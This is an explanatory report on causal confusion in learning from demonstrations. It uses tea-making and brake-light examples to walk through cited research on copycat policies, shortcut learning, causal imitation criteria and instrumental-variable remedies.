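# Causal confusion between incidental habits and goals in learning from demonstrations

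## What a demonstration shows besides its goal

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system acquires a skill from records of someone performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But a record of skilled behavior also contains much that is irrelevant to the skill, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats picking out the relevant part as a central challenge. A system that picks out the wrong part can do well on every recording and then fail when circumstances change. One form of this failure is causal confusion, in which the system relies on something that merely accompanied the demonstrator's actions or success as if it were the cause.

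In a hypothetical demonstration, a woman films herself making tea. She fills a glass kettle, switches it on, waits until the water boils, pours it over the leaves and adds milk at the end. She always lifts the kettle with her left hand and always films in the same kitchen, which has blue tiles behind the counter and a window above the kettle that fogs over when the water boils. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that people across India earn money by recording their domestic work for robot developers. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that one Californian firm, Micro1, has about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries, who together send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. The firm expects at least ten hours a week from each contributor. Someone who films at home at that rate for a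 year supplies about 500 hours of video of one household and one pair of hands.

A system trained on the tea recordings could learn several things besides the goal, a cup of hot tea. The person lifts with her left hand out of habit, a way of acting that persists through past repetition and that she does not value for itself. She would not mind if someone else lifted with the right. If everyone in her town adds the milk last, that is a convention, a regularity that most people in a group share whether or not the task needs it. The fogged window and the blue tiles are nuisance cues, which are visible to the camera and correlate with the right action or with success but are irrelevant to the task.

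In one person's recordings, a habit and a convention look the same because she always does both. Footage of her neighbors would show that using the left hand is her own habit, but if they all add milk last, that convention would still look like part of making tea. Footage from other kitchens would show that the tiles are incidental. Ravi Rajalingam, whose company Objectways collects such video, told Yang that kitchens and even broomsticks in India differ a lot from American ones and that variety matters. Some of his customers still pay extra for footage of American homes because they expect Americans to buy household robots first. Customer demand therefore partly determines which cues vary in the data.

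### Policies, rewards and how a system learns them

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. For a tea-making robot, an observation might be a camera image and an action might be an arm movement. A reward function defines what the robot should achieve by scoring situations and actions, with higher scores for better ones. An engineer usually writes this function, and reinforcement learning then searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

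Behavioral cloning uses no reward. It takes recorded pairs of an observation o and the action a that the person took, and trains a policy π by supervised learning to predict a from o. A common version minimizes the sum of −log π(a | o) over all pairs, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action. Each time the woman reaches for the kettle with her left hand, a policy that gives equal probability to either hand adds log 2, about 0.69, to the sum, while a policy that is certain of the left hand adds nothing. Equal probability for the kettle and the toaster also adds 0.69, and the sum has no term for why she chose that hand or the kettle.

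Inverse reinforcement learning infers the hidden reward function that best explains the demonstrations (*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, 2026). The system can then optimize a policy for that reward, which may reach the goal in ways the person never showed. In preference learning, a person watches pairs of clips and picks the better one of each pair, and the system fits a reward function that scores the chosen clips higher. This report uses "reward learner" for any system that learns a reward function, whether from demonstrations, preferences or video. A cloned policy that has absorbed something unwanted repeats it, whereas a reward learner builds it into the reward function, and a policy later trained on that reward will seek it out.

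### Correlation, cause and intervention

In the tea recordings, the boiling water fogs the window and prompts the woman to pour, so the fog and the pouring are correlated even though the fog does not make her pour. A variable that influences two others in this way is called a confounder. Confounders can be badly misleading. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) imagine a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the records will show worse outcomes for the expensive ones, because the patients' prior health affects both the prescription and the result.

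To find out whether fog matters to the woman, someone would have to fog the window with a spray bottle at a random moment and watch what she does. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, rather than observing it, to see what changes. Suppose a five-minute recording contains one pour and is divided into thirty ten-second stretches. The chance that she starts to pour in a randomly chosen stretch is 1 in 30. In a stretch where the window has just fogged by itself, the chance is close to 1. After the spray, it is 1 in 30 again. In standard notation, do(fog) means that the window was sprayed, so p(pour | fog) is near 1, while p(pour | do(fog)) equals p(pour). Kaddour and colleagues give a similar example with an espresso machine. The barometer reading predicts the pressure in the boiler well, but breaking the barometer and forcing its reading to zero does not change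 the pressure.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe demonstrations in these terms. Some features of the observation influence the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables. The confounder in their account is the previous moment, that is, the previous situation together with the previous action, which shapes everything visible now. Nuisance correlations therefore need no bad luck. The woman switched on the kettle herself, and her own act fogged the window a few minutes later, much as a driver's braking turns on a light on the dashboard. Behavior that extends over time leaves traces of itself in view of the camera.

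A policy that pours when the window fogs works in this kitchen on most days, but it fails under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use. Sometimes the setting changes. In a kitchen with no window near the kettle, the robot waits forever, and on a cold morning when the window fogged before anyone touched the kettle, it pours cold water. The policy can also cause the shift itself. The woman chose every action in the recordings, but now that the robot is choosing, its mistakes lead to situations she never got into, such as a pot of leaves soaking in cold water. Textbooks often call this covariate shift.

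Some failures under distribution shift have causes other than causal confusion. *Physical AI* gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which takes the robot to views missing from the recordings, and advises engineers to examine data coverage and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself. De Haan and colleagues add that a shift disrupts the link between nuisance variables and the expert's action but does not change the action's true causes. For example, boiling water would make the woman pour in any kitchen. By their analysis, a policy is robust to shift if it correctly models p(a | do(o)), the expert's action when someone sets the observation from outside.

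A cue can also come simply from how someone assembled the data. In a task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot pulls a target book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. The experimenters included both pulls equally often, but each occurred more often with a different background color. They then tested the policy only against a white background, which had appeared more often with horizontal pulls. Correlation also seems to have misled one diagnostic method, which trained classifiers to distinguish failed states from successful ones. It apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book when the white background was the cause.

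### Why held-out accuracy cannot choose between two rules

The usual check on a trained system is held-out accuracy, its accuracy on recordings from the same source that were kept out of training. Suppose there are 200 recordings of someone making tea, 160 for training and 40 for the check. One rule is to pour when the water boils, and another is to pour when the window fogs. If the two events coincide in all 200 recordings, both rules predict every action correctly, in training and in the check. Another 4,000 recordings from the same kitchen would not help if the two events always coincide there, because both rules would make the same predictions and so have the same error on any sample.

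Real correlations are rarely perfect, and the exceptions carry information. But if the window stays clear in one recording out of 200, the fog rule still gets 99.5 percent of the recordings right, and few engineers would treat a 0.5 percent error as a warning.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, every moon was in the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules can separate the two categories in this data: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. All three also work on new images from the same source. The network had learned location, and when the researchers broke the link between location and category, its performance fell to random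 guessing. They call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on data like the training data but fails when the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data determines which one a network learns. The network in the star experiment was fully connected, meaning that every pixel feeds every unit of the next layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that in practical systems, from medical imaging to language processing, a single training procedure can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently in deployment.

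This ambiguity also affects methods that learn a reward function from demonstrations. One function might reward any cup of tea, and another only tea made with the left hand. Because the woman uses her left hand in every recording, each recording scores equally well under both functions.

### Mistaking a correlate for a cause, and a habit for a goal

A learner can make two different errors with the recordings. It can mistake a correlate for a cause, for example by concluding that the fog made the woman pour, when the fog had no influence on her. It can also mistake a habit for a goal. In that case it correctly finds that she reaches for the kettle with her left hand out of habit, and would do so in any kitchen, but it then treats using the left hand as part of what she wants. Conventions raise the same problem, since the custom in her town really is why the milk goes in last.

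Removing a policy's dependence on fog does not remove the left-handed habit it copies from the woman. Suppose an engineer sprays the window, changes the tiles, moves the kettle, records the woman's response each time and trains a policy that matches those responses in every condition. The policy no longer depends on fog or tiles, but it still lifts with the left hand because the woman did so in every condition. The formalism of de Haan and colleagues explains why. It treats an action as a function of its causes and some noise, a = f(causes, noise), and their remedy is to find the right list of causes. Correcting that list does not remove the habit, because the habit is part of f, the way the woman responds to a boiling kettle. Her wish for tea is mixed into f as well, so a perfect estimate of f contains both.

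The errors are also judged by different standards. The engineer can catch the fog error by checking whether the woman would pour when the robot does. The same kind of comparison doesn't reveal the error about the hand, because there the robot does just what she would do. To catch that one, the engineer needs to know what the woman would accept or object to, which her ordinary tea-making may never show. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the related point that even a flawless imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly, because it reproduces behavior that does not fully reflect what the expert intended.

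Some recordings do contain hints about which features are secondary to the goal. People favor certain postures, such as a lowered elbow, to stay comfortable and avoid fatigue, and they give them up when the task requires it, such as when an obstacle is in the way. *Exploiting Ergonomic Priors in Human-to-Robot Task Transfer* (2020) calls such features secondary to the task, and observes that traditional imitation methods treat behavior as one monolithic policy, which leaves no room for ranking features. A recording with an obstacle in it would be evidence that the posture ranks below the goal, but even a hundred recordings without an obstacle would not be.

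A cloned policy that copies the demonstrator's use of her left hand is doing what it was trained to do, and in a similar kitchen this seems acceptable because the habit does no harm. The habit becomes a problem when a lit stove stands between the robot's left arm and the kettle. Copying the habit is harder to defend in a reward learner, because a reward function is supposed to represent what the demonstrator wants, and one that credits left-handed lifting misrepresents it. A policy that optimizes this function might carry the kettle around the table to get it into the left gripper. Reward learners can also learn to reward nuisance cues. For example, if every finished cup in the videos stood in front of blue tiles, an empty cup in front of blue tiles may earn credit.

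### Regularities worth keeping

Discarding every regularity that the task does not strictly need would also be a mistake. A driver can get from one town to the next on either side of the road, and the convention differs between countries. But everyone on the road wants the car to keep to the legal side, and a learner that discarded the convention as incidental would cause fatal crashes.

Household tasks have milder versions. In the example from *Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (2019), a robot has to return a pepper shaker to its place next to the salt, and demonstrations that meet the user's specification stay away from fragile objects. The paper describes the specifications that the network learns as regularities observed in human behavior. This gives the right result for the fragile objects, but the same procedure, trained only on the tea recordings,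 could make left-handed lifting a specification too.

Two owners of the same robot can differ on whether they want a regularity. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended rule depends on who is judging. The woman may like the robot to put the kettle back with its handle to the left, where she can reach it, while her right-handed neighbor would find this a nuisance. The robot should treat the handle differently in the two homes, and its developers cannot learn that from her videos.

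## How a cloned policy mistakes an effect of braking for its cause

When a driver presses the brake, an indicator lights up on the dashboard. De Haan and colleagues use this light to explain causal confusion, which the published version of their paper calls causal misidentification. Later work treats the paper as the founding result, and *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) credits it with establishing that behavioral cloning is non-causal. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes the problem as common.

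In the example, two networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's input shows the windshield and the dashboard, while model B's input is the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, model B drives well, but model A does worse despite having more information, because it brakes only when the brake light is already on. This is a thought experiment, and the paper's own experiments use simpler tasks, but a small calculation shows why a network might rely on the light instead of the road.

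### A rule that is right on 98 percent of steps

Suppose a recording has 10,000 time steps. The driver brakes on 1,000 of them, in 100 spells that average ten steps each. The light at each step shows whether he was braking at the step before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong twice per spell. On the first step of the spell, the driver brakes while the light is still off, and on the first step after the spell, he has released the pedal while the light is still on. With 200 errors in total, the rule is right on 98 percent of steps. It would score about the same on held-out recordings, because the driver brakes in similar spells there.

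Another policy brakes whenever a pedestrian detector fires. The detector sometimes misses a person or reacts to a mailbox, so the policy matches the driver on 95 percent of steps. It makes 500 errors, while the light rule makes 200. Choosing the policy with the higher held-out accuracy therefore means choosing the light rule.

On the road, the car starts with the light off, so the rule does not brake and the light stays off. This repeats at every step, so the car never brakes. If a fault switched the light on, the car would keep braking indefinitely. The rule's agreement with the driver falls only to 90 percent, because he would not have braked on 9,000 of the steps, but the car hits everyone he would have stopped for. The detector policy stays at roughly 95 percent, since its previous action hardly affects whether someone is in the road.

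Giving the network both inputs does not solve the problem. Suppose the detector errs at random on 5 percent of the braking steps and 5 percent of the others. The light is off on 9,000 steps. The driver starts to brake on 100 of these, and the detector fires on 95 of them. He does not brake on the other 8,900, and the detector fires falsely on 445. So when the light is off and the detector fires, the driver brakes in only 95 of 540 cases, or about 18 percent, and the best guess is that he won't. The most accurate rule that uses both inputs is to brake when the light is on and the detector fires. This rule is right on 98.5 percent of steps, but a policy that follows it never starts to brake either.

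A policy could also sample its actions from the probabilities it has learned. If its only input were the light, it would start to brake on about one step in 90, whether or not anyone was in the road.

The light is useful in this calculation only because the detector makes mistakes. If the detector were always right, the network could predict every action from the road alone.

### The causal graph

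De Haan and colleagues call the current observation X and the expert's action A. X consists of variables X₁ to Xₙ, such as the state of the light and the position of a pedestrian. In their causal graph, arrows run to A from each true cause but not from nuisance variables. Arrows also run from the previous situation and action, which together form the confounder Z, to every part of X.

In the braking example, the driver braked a moment ago because someone was in the road, and his braking switched on the light. The person is still there, so he keeps braking. The light and the current braking therefore occur together, although neither causes the other. A May 2019 preprint by de Haan and colleagues describes the light itself as representing a confounder. The published version calls it a nuisance variable, which fits the graph better because the light does not influence anything the driver does.

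With the numbers above, p(brake | light on) is 0.9, since the driver keeps braking on 900 of the 1,000 steps with the light on. p(brake | light off) is about 0.01, since the driver brakes on 100 of the other 9,000. Now suppose an experimenter rewires the light and switches it at random. The driver ignores it and brakes on 10 percent of steps as before, so p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) are both 0.1.

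An intervention removes all arrows in the graph that lead into the variable the experimenter sets. Without the arrow from Z to the light, nothing connects the light with the braking. The arrow from the pedestrian to the braking remains because it leads out of X. Deployment breaks the same link, which is why de Haan and colleagues want a policy to model p(A | do(X)) instead of p(A | X).

De Haan and colleagues also prove that a learner needs the correct graph to get these probabilities right. They assume that the learner's model is faithful, meaning that two variables are independent in its probabilities only where the graph implies it. After an intervention on all of X, the variables independent of A are exactly those with no arrow to A. If the learner's model and the expert's give the same probabilities under every intervention, the same variables must have arrows to A in both, so the graphs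 are the same. With n variables there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, and the paper's remedy searches them by consulting the expert or trying out policies. Even with the correct graph, the policy would keep a driver's habits, like the left hand in the tea recordings.

### Five tasks with the previous action added

The experiments used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained cloned policies with and without the previous action in the input, using the same architecture and demonstrations.

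In MountainCar and Hopper, the input is a list of numbers. One version included the previous action in the list, and the other had random noise in its place. In the games, the researchers printed the previous action on the screen as a small white number in one version and left the screen unchanged in the other. Like the brake light, the number shows what the expert has just done but does not influence what the expert does next.

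Policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did, even with training sets of up to about 300,000 examples in Hopper and 800,000 in Pong. The harm evidently depends a lot on the game. In the preprint's figures, adding the previous action lowered the reward in Pong from 15.0 to −4.0, so the policy went from winning comfortably to losing. The reward fell from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown, but only from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro.

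The paper reports near-zero validation error for all the policies, with and without the added action, though the plots in the preprint show validation losses well above zero in several tasks, and the axis for Pong runs from about 0.5 to 1.75. The comparison between the two versions matters more than the size of the losses. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower validation loss but played worse, just as the light rule does better than the detector on recordings but fails on the road.

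A follow-up, *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021), used the printed number in 27 Atari games. It found the same mismatch in Pong, where a cloned policy's accuracy on five held-out demonstrations did not track its score in the game.

The MountainCar data also show why de Haan and colleagues did not infer the causal graph from the recordings. They measured how many bits of information each variable carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action carried 0.654, so ranking by correlation alone would place it above one of the causes. A standard test in causal discovery measures how much information each variable adds once Z is known. The causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the previous action added 0.027. Taken at face value, these figures mean that nothing in the observation causes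 the action.

The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous state and action determine the car's current position, so that position adds no information beyond them, even though the expert acts on it. De Haan and colleagues point out that much of the state in realistic tasks is deterministic in this way, such as a constant goal or the frame of the car around the windshield.

### Evidence from a driving simulator

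The researchers planted the cue themselves in these five tasks. For evidence from a more natural setting, they turned to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game's own navigation system supplied 2.5 million frames of demonstrations. The policies received a front camera image and an overhead view of the vehicles and pedestrians detected in that image. In some versions the overhead view also showed the car's recent path, and in others it showed a road map.

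Wang and colleagues tested each policy on held-out data and then let it drive in eight places not in the training data. When the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention. On the held-out data they measured what they call perplexity, the average of −log π for the demonstrator's action, so lower is better.

| Overhead view | Addition | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
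|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up | none | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel up | recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel up | road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 4.12 |
| North up | none | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North up | recent path | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |
| North up | road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 3.46 |

In the first two rows, which De Haan and colleagues reproduce, perplexity improved from 0.989 to 0.834 when the recent path was in view, which is like raising the typical probability of the demonstrator's action from 37 to 43 percent. But the car covered only about half the distance between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 ± 5.72, compared with 3.38 ± 2.55). The results varied widely between runs, so it is useful support that the north-up versions, which De Haan and colleagues do not reproduce, show the same pattern.

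De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is prevalent in realistic settings. That seems too strong. A drawing of the recent path shows what the car has just been doing, so a policy could learn to continue it, as model A continues to brake, but nobody altered the path in the image to see whether the policy's action changed. A simpler possibility is that once the policy drives, its own wobbly path appears in the overhead view, and the network may handle this badly because the demonstrator's paths never looked like that. Wang and colleagues themselves blame behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit to the demonstrator's data.

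### More information, worse behavior

De Haan and colleagues see a sign of causal confusion when a policy given more information does worse after conditions shift. This symptom can have other causes, since an extra input can also do harm by making the task harder to learn. Adding the road map made the driving worse too, although a map does not show what the driver did a moment ago. Wang and colleagues write in the caption that the map also improved the fit to held-out data, but their numbers show a slightly worse fit, 1.010 against 0.989 and 0.975 against 0.969. An extra input that improves held-out accuracy but worsens behavior, as the recent path did, is stronger evidence of causal confusion, because the network has then found something that does predict the demonstrator's actions. Even so, only an intervention on the input can confirm that the policy relies on it.

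The planted cues are a weakness of the benchmark results, but ordinary Pong suggests that a cue need not be planted. In the 2021 follow-up, policies trained on the normal screen did badly when the researchers covered the score, while policies trained with the score covered played well whether or not it was visible. The first group had apparently learned to use the score to predict the expert's moves. The five tasks also provide little evidence about habits. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and the experiments measured reward, so an expert's quirk that lost no points would not have shown up.

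Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis of causal confusion. They accept that policies rely too heavily on previous actions, but they see this as ordinary covariate shift, made worse because a policy's actions feed back into its own inputs. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the run's length. They found no true confounder in the 2019 experiments, because the learner observes every variable. If the learner also has unlimited recordings that cover every situation, p(A | do(X)) equals p(A | X) and plain cloning finds the right policy. On this view, the failures come from too little data or from a network that cannot represent the expert.

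They also report that weak cloning results from earlier papers, including this one, became reasonable with stronger optimization and different kinds of model. With 25 expert runs per task, adding the previous action in MountainCar slightly improved the average reward, from −107.8 to −105.4. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the average reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451, with a large spread between runs. The earlier MountainCar result therefore looks fragile. However, their comparison with and without the previous action does not include Hopper or the Atari games, so it does not explain the large drops in Pong and UpNDown.

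Spencer and colleagues are right about the formal point, and the braking example shows when it applies. With a perfect detector, the recording contains 100 steps on which the light is off and a person is in the road, and the driver brakes on all of them. Enough such steps would teach a flexible network to ignore the light. With the imperfect detector, no amount of data helps, because the most accurate rule available still doesn't brake until the light is on. The policy can't observe everything the driver reacts to, and the light supplies some of the missing information.

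Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if something unobserved influences both the observation and the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction, showing that cloning can match the expert when there is no unobserved confounding and giving a driving example in which it fails because there is. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) constructs a route choice that lasts a single step, so errors cannot compound and the learner meets the same situations as the expert. Methods that correct for covariate shift then return the same policy as plain cloning and do not remove the confounding.

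*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the 2019 paper does not model hidden confounders explicitly. In its own version of the brake-light example, the hidden variable is the road hazard, which makes the driver brake, and his braking turns on the light.

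## When past actions stand in for what the learner cannot see

Even without a brake light or a printed number, a policy can often infer the driver's previous action from two consecutive camera frames. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use the term "copycat problem" for a policy that recovers the previous action from the history and repeats it. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action matches every step of the recording except the one where he pulls away, but when it controls the car itself, it never pulls away.

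The history is useful because a single frame shows where the other cars are but not how fast they are moving. Comparing two frames reveals their speed, but it also reveals the driver's last action, which the learner can copy. Wen and colleagues expect copying when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the history makes past actions easy to recover. They cite several earlier studies in which learners given a single frame behaved best, even though longer histories improved the fit to held-out demonstrations.

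One test for the copying of past actions used six simulated robots, with policies that see the last two observations. For each robot, a small separate network learned to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's runs. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. In Humanoid, it was nearly forty times lower for the clone. The clone was more predictable in all six tasks, and its reward tended to be worst where this gap was widest. One walking robot kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

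A robot that gets stuck for some other reason also produces predictable actions, so these figures don't prove that copying caused the problem. A better test is to remove the information about the previous action and see whether the robot improves.

### Taking the previous action out of the features

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose splitting the policy into two networks. An encoder turns the history into a list of features, and a decoder turns the features into an action. They add a third network, the adversary, and train it to predict the previous action from the features. They train the encoder to make the adversary's error large while keeping the decoder's error on the current action small.

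In this simple form, the method removes too much. In the braking example, the driver's current and previous actions agree on 98 percent of steps, so features with no information about the previous action would have almost none about the current one either. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action. It can then predict the previous action on 98 percent of steps without any features, so removing what the two actions share from the features does not reduce the penalty. The penalty falls on features that help predict the previous action on the other 2 percent of steps, where the driver has just pressed or released the pedal and a copycat gets the current action wrong.

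They also add noise to the features and charge a penalty for transmitting information through them, a device called an information bottleneck. The full objective, which the encoder and decoder minimize and the adversary maximizes, is

loss(decoder(e), aₜ) + λ · KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · loss(adversary(μ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

Here e is the noisy feature list, μ is its mean, and KL measures how far the distribution of e is from standard random noise. The weights λ and α set the strength of the bottleneck and the adversary.

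For the main test, the researchers hid velocities and forces, so the policies received only joint positions. The table gives the mean reward over five training runs.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
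| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

The remedy raised the reward in every task, though the Humanoid policy still scored far below its expert. The second observation also helped on its own in five of the six tasks. In these experiments, copying seems to have kept the policies from getting the full benefit of a history, but the history did no clear net harm.

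Selecting by held-out accuracy would have favored the worse policy. In Hopper, the version with the adversary but no bottleneck had about ten times the held-out prediction error of plain cloning (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it earned a higher reward (683 against 293).

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing the previous action. Wen and colleagues consider the adversary the most important component, and in Hopper it helped much more than the bottleneck. But in Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did about as well as the adversary alone, and the bottleneck discourages detail of every kind. The method also requires someone to know in advance that the previous action causes the problem. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement with images as input, which matters because most robots that learn from demonstrations have cameras.

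### A stopped car stays stopped

Even a policy that receives no history can get stuck in place if its input includes the car's speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA on demonstrations from a program that could see the simulator's full state. The policy received one camera image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stopped car almost always stays stopped. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

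A car that strictly followed the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" would never leave its first red light. Codevilla and colleagues' NoCrash benchmark counts this as a failure because the car has to reach its destination within a time limit. The same car would score well on a benchmark that counted only collisions.

The speed can't be hidden from the policy as the brake light can, because a policy that doesn't know its speed can't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed. Codevilla and colleagues instead gave the network a second task, predicting the speed from the image. The controller and the speed predictor share the same image features, so these features have to capture things that correlate with a car's speed, such as free space ahead, curves and the color of the traffic light. This is meant to make the controller rely more on these cues and less on the speed reading, but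 the method doesn't prevent it from using the reading as before.

### What the demonstrator saw and the recording omits

The previous action is such a good predictor because it depends on what the demonstrator noticed. In the braking example, the driver sees every pedestrian, while the policy's detector errs on 5 percent of steps. When the detector reports no pedestrian and the brake light is off, the driver brakes on 5 of 8,460 steps, or 0.06 percent. When the detector reports no pedestrian but the light is on, he brakes on 45 of 140, or 32 percent. Braking is more than 500 times as likely with the light on because the light indicates that, a moment ago, the driver saw something the detector may have missed.

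This evidence disappears once the policy is driving, because its last action reflects only what it had already detected. Having just braked gives it no new information about the road, but a copycat treats its own actions as if a better-informed driver had chosen them. In the notation of interventions, p(pedestrian | driver braked) is high, while p(pedestrian | do(brake)) is no higher than usual.

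A previous action can also reveal who is acting. If a thousand people film themselves making tea, the hand each person uses to lift the cup predicts well which hand they will use to lift the kettle. A policy that sees past actions could pick up a left-handed person's habit halfway through a task and continue it.

### When an imitator can still match the demonstrator

A learner can sometimes match an expert's performance without seeing everything the expert acted on. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask when a learner can be sure of doing so, given the recordings and a causal graph but no record of the reward. Plain cloning works if the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action. Otherwise, the learner needs a set Z of observable variables that meets what they call the π-backdoor criterion. Z meets it if the action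 and the outcome are independent given Z once every arrow leading out of the action is deleted from the graph. The learner can then clone the expert's action from Z and do equally well.

Suppose the woman from the tea recordings has a steel kettle and pours when she hears the water boil, but the camera records no sound. If the water is boiling at half of the moments when she has to choose, a policy that matches how often she pours will choose at random, pouring half of the time, and half of its choices will be wrong. The state of the water influences both her pouring and the tea, and nothing visible blocks the connection. But if the kettle displays the temperature, the policy can use that, since the state of the water affects the tea only through its temperature.

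Suppose the expert chooses a blue or a white cup depending on what is on the radio. The policy receives no audio and often picks a different cup, but the tea is just as good. Because the criterion concerns the outcome, a learner can meet it while failing to predict many of the expert's actions.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the criterion to tasks with many actions, each of which needs its own set. It also proves that the criterion is complete, meaning that if no suitable sets exist, no method can guarantee a match from the graph and the recordings. All of this assumes that someone knows the graph.

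It also becomes unwieldy for long tasks. With a thousand steps, the graph has thousands of variables, and the sets grow as the task goes on. The March 2026 technical report *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* assumes that no causal arrow spans more than k steps and that the same causal structure repeats throughout. Under these assumptions, one can solve a stretch of k + 1 steps and slide the solution along the task. The resulting window becomes the input to two existing methods in which the learner practices in the environment. SQIL applies reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each recorded expert step and 0 for each of the learner's own. IQ-Learn fits a value function whose implied reward agrees with the expert's behavior.

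In the main test, a simulated four-legged "ant" walks through a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing, while the learner instead has a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass predicts the expert's turns in the recordings, but not when the wind changes. In the medium maze, the expert reached the goal in 87.6 percent of runs, compared with 90.7 percent for SQIL with the causal window and 77.9 percent for plain cloning with the window. All four methods that used the compass had a success rate of zero.

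When the wind kept its original distribution, the practicing methods earned similar returns with and without the compass, and the compass sometimes helped. Testing under the conditions of the recordings would therefore not have exposed the problem. The size of the gap is partly due to the design, because the researchers built the environment and drew the graph, so they knew to exclude the compass. They also acknowledge that hiding the body's orientation violates the full criterion, so theory does not guarantee the good results in the maze.

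### Disturbances that persist

Wind can also corrupt the recorded actions. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter pilot who intends one heading while a steady wind produces another. The same wind has already moved the aircraft, so the error in the recorded action correlates with the position from which the pilot is steering. The error therefore doesn't average out over many recordings, as it would if it were independent at each step.

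We can calculate the size of the error in a simple model. Let s be a drone's distance from its course. Every second, the pilot steers back half of that distance and the wind adds u, so the recorded movement is −0.5s + u. Each puff of wind pushes equally hard for two seconds, and the puffs are independent with variance 1. The variance of s is then 4, and its covariance with the current wind is 1. A policy that predicts the recorded movement from s learns a slope of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, so it corrects half as strongly as the pilot, however many flights the recordings contain. In the same wind, the variance of its distance from the course would be 8, compared with 4 for the pilot.

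*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) solves this with an instrumental variable, a tool from econometrics that is related to the input but unrelated to the disturbance. In the drone model, the distance from the course one second earlier is a valid instrument because the puffs that produced it have died down. Dividing its covariance with the current movement (−1.5) by its covariance with the current distance (3) gives −0.5, the pilot's true rule. Of the paper's two algorithms, DoubIL can use a simulator and ResiduIL needs only recordings. Both compared favorably with cloning on simulated control tasks. They aim to recover what the pilot meant to do, whether or not it was good flying, so if she habitually overcorrects, they learn that too.

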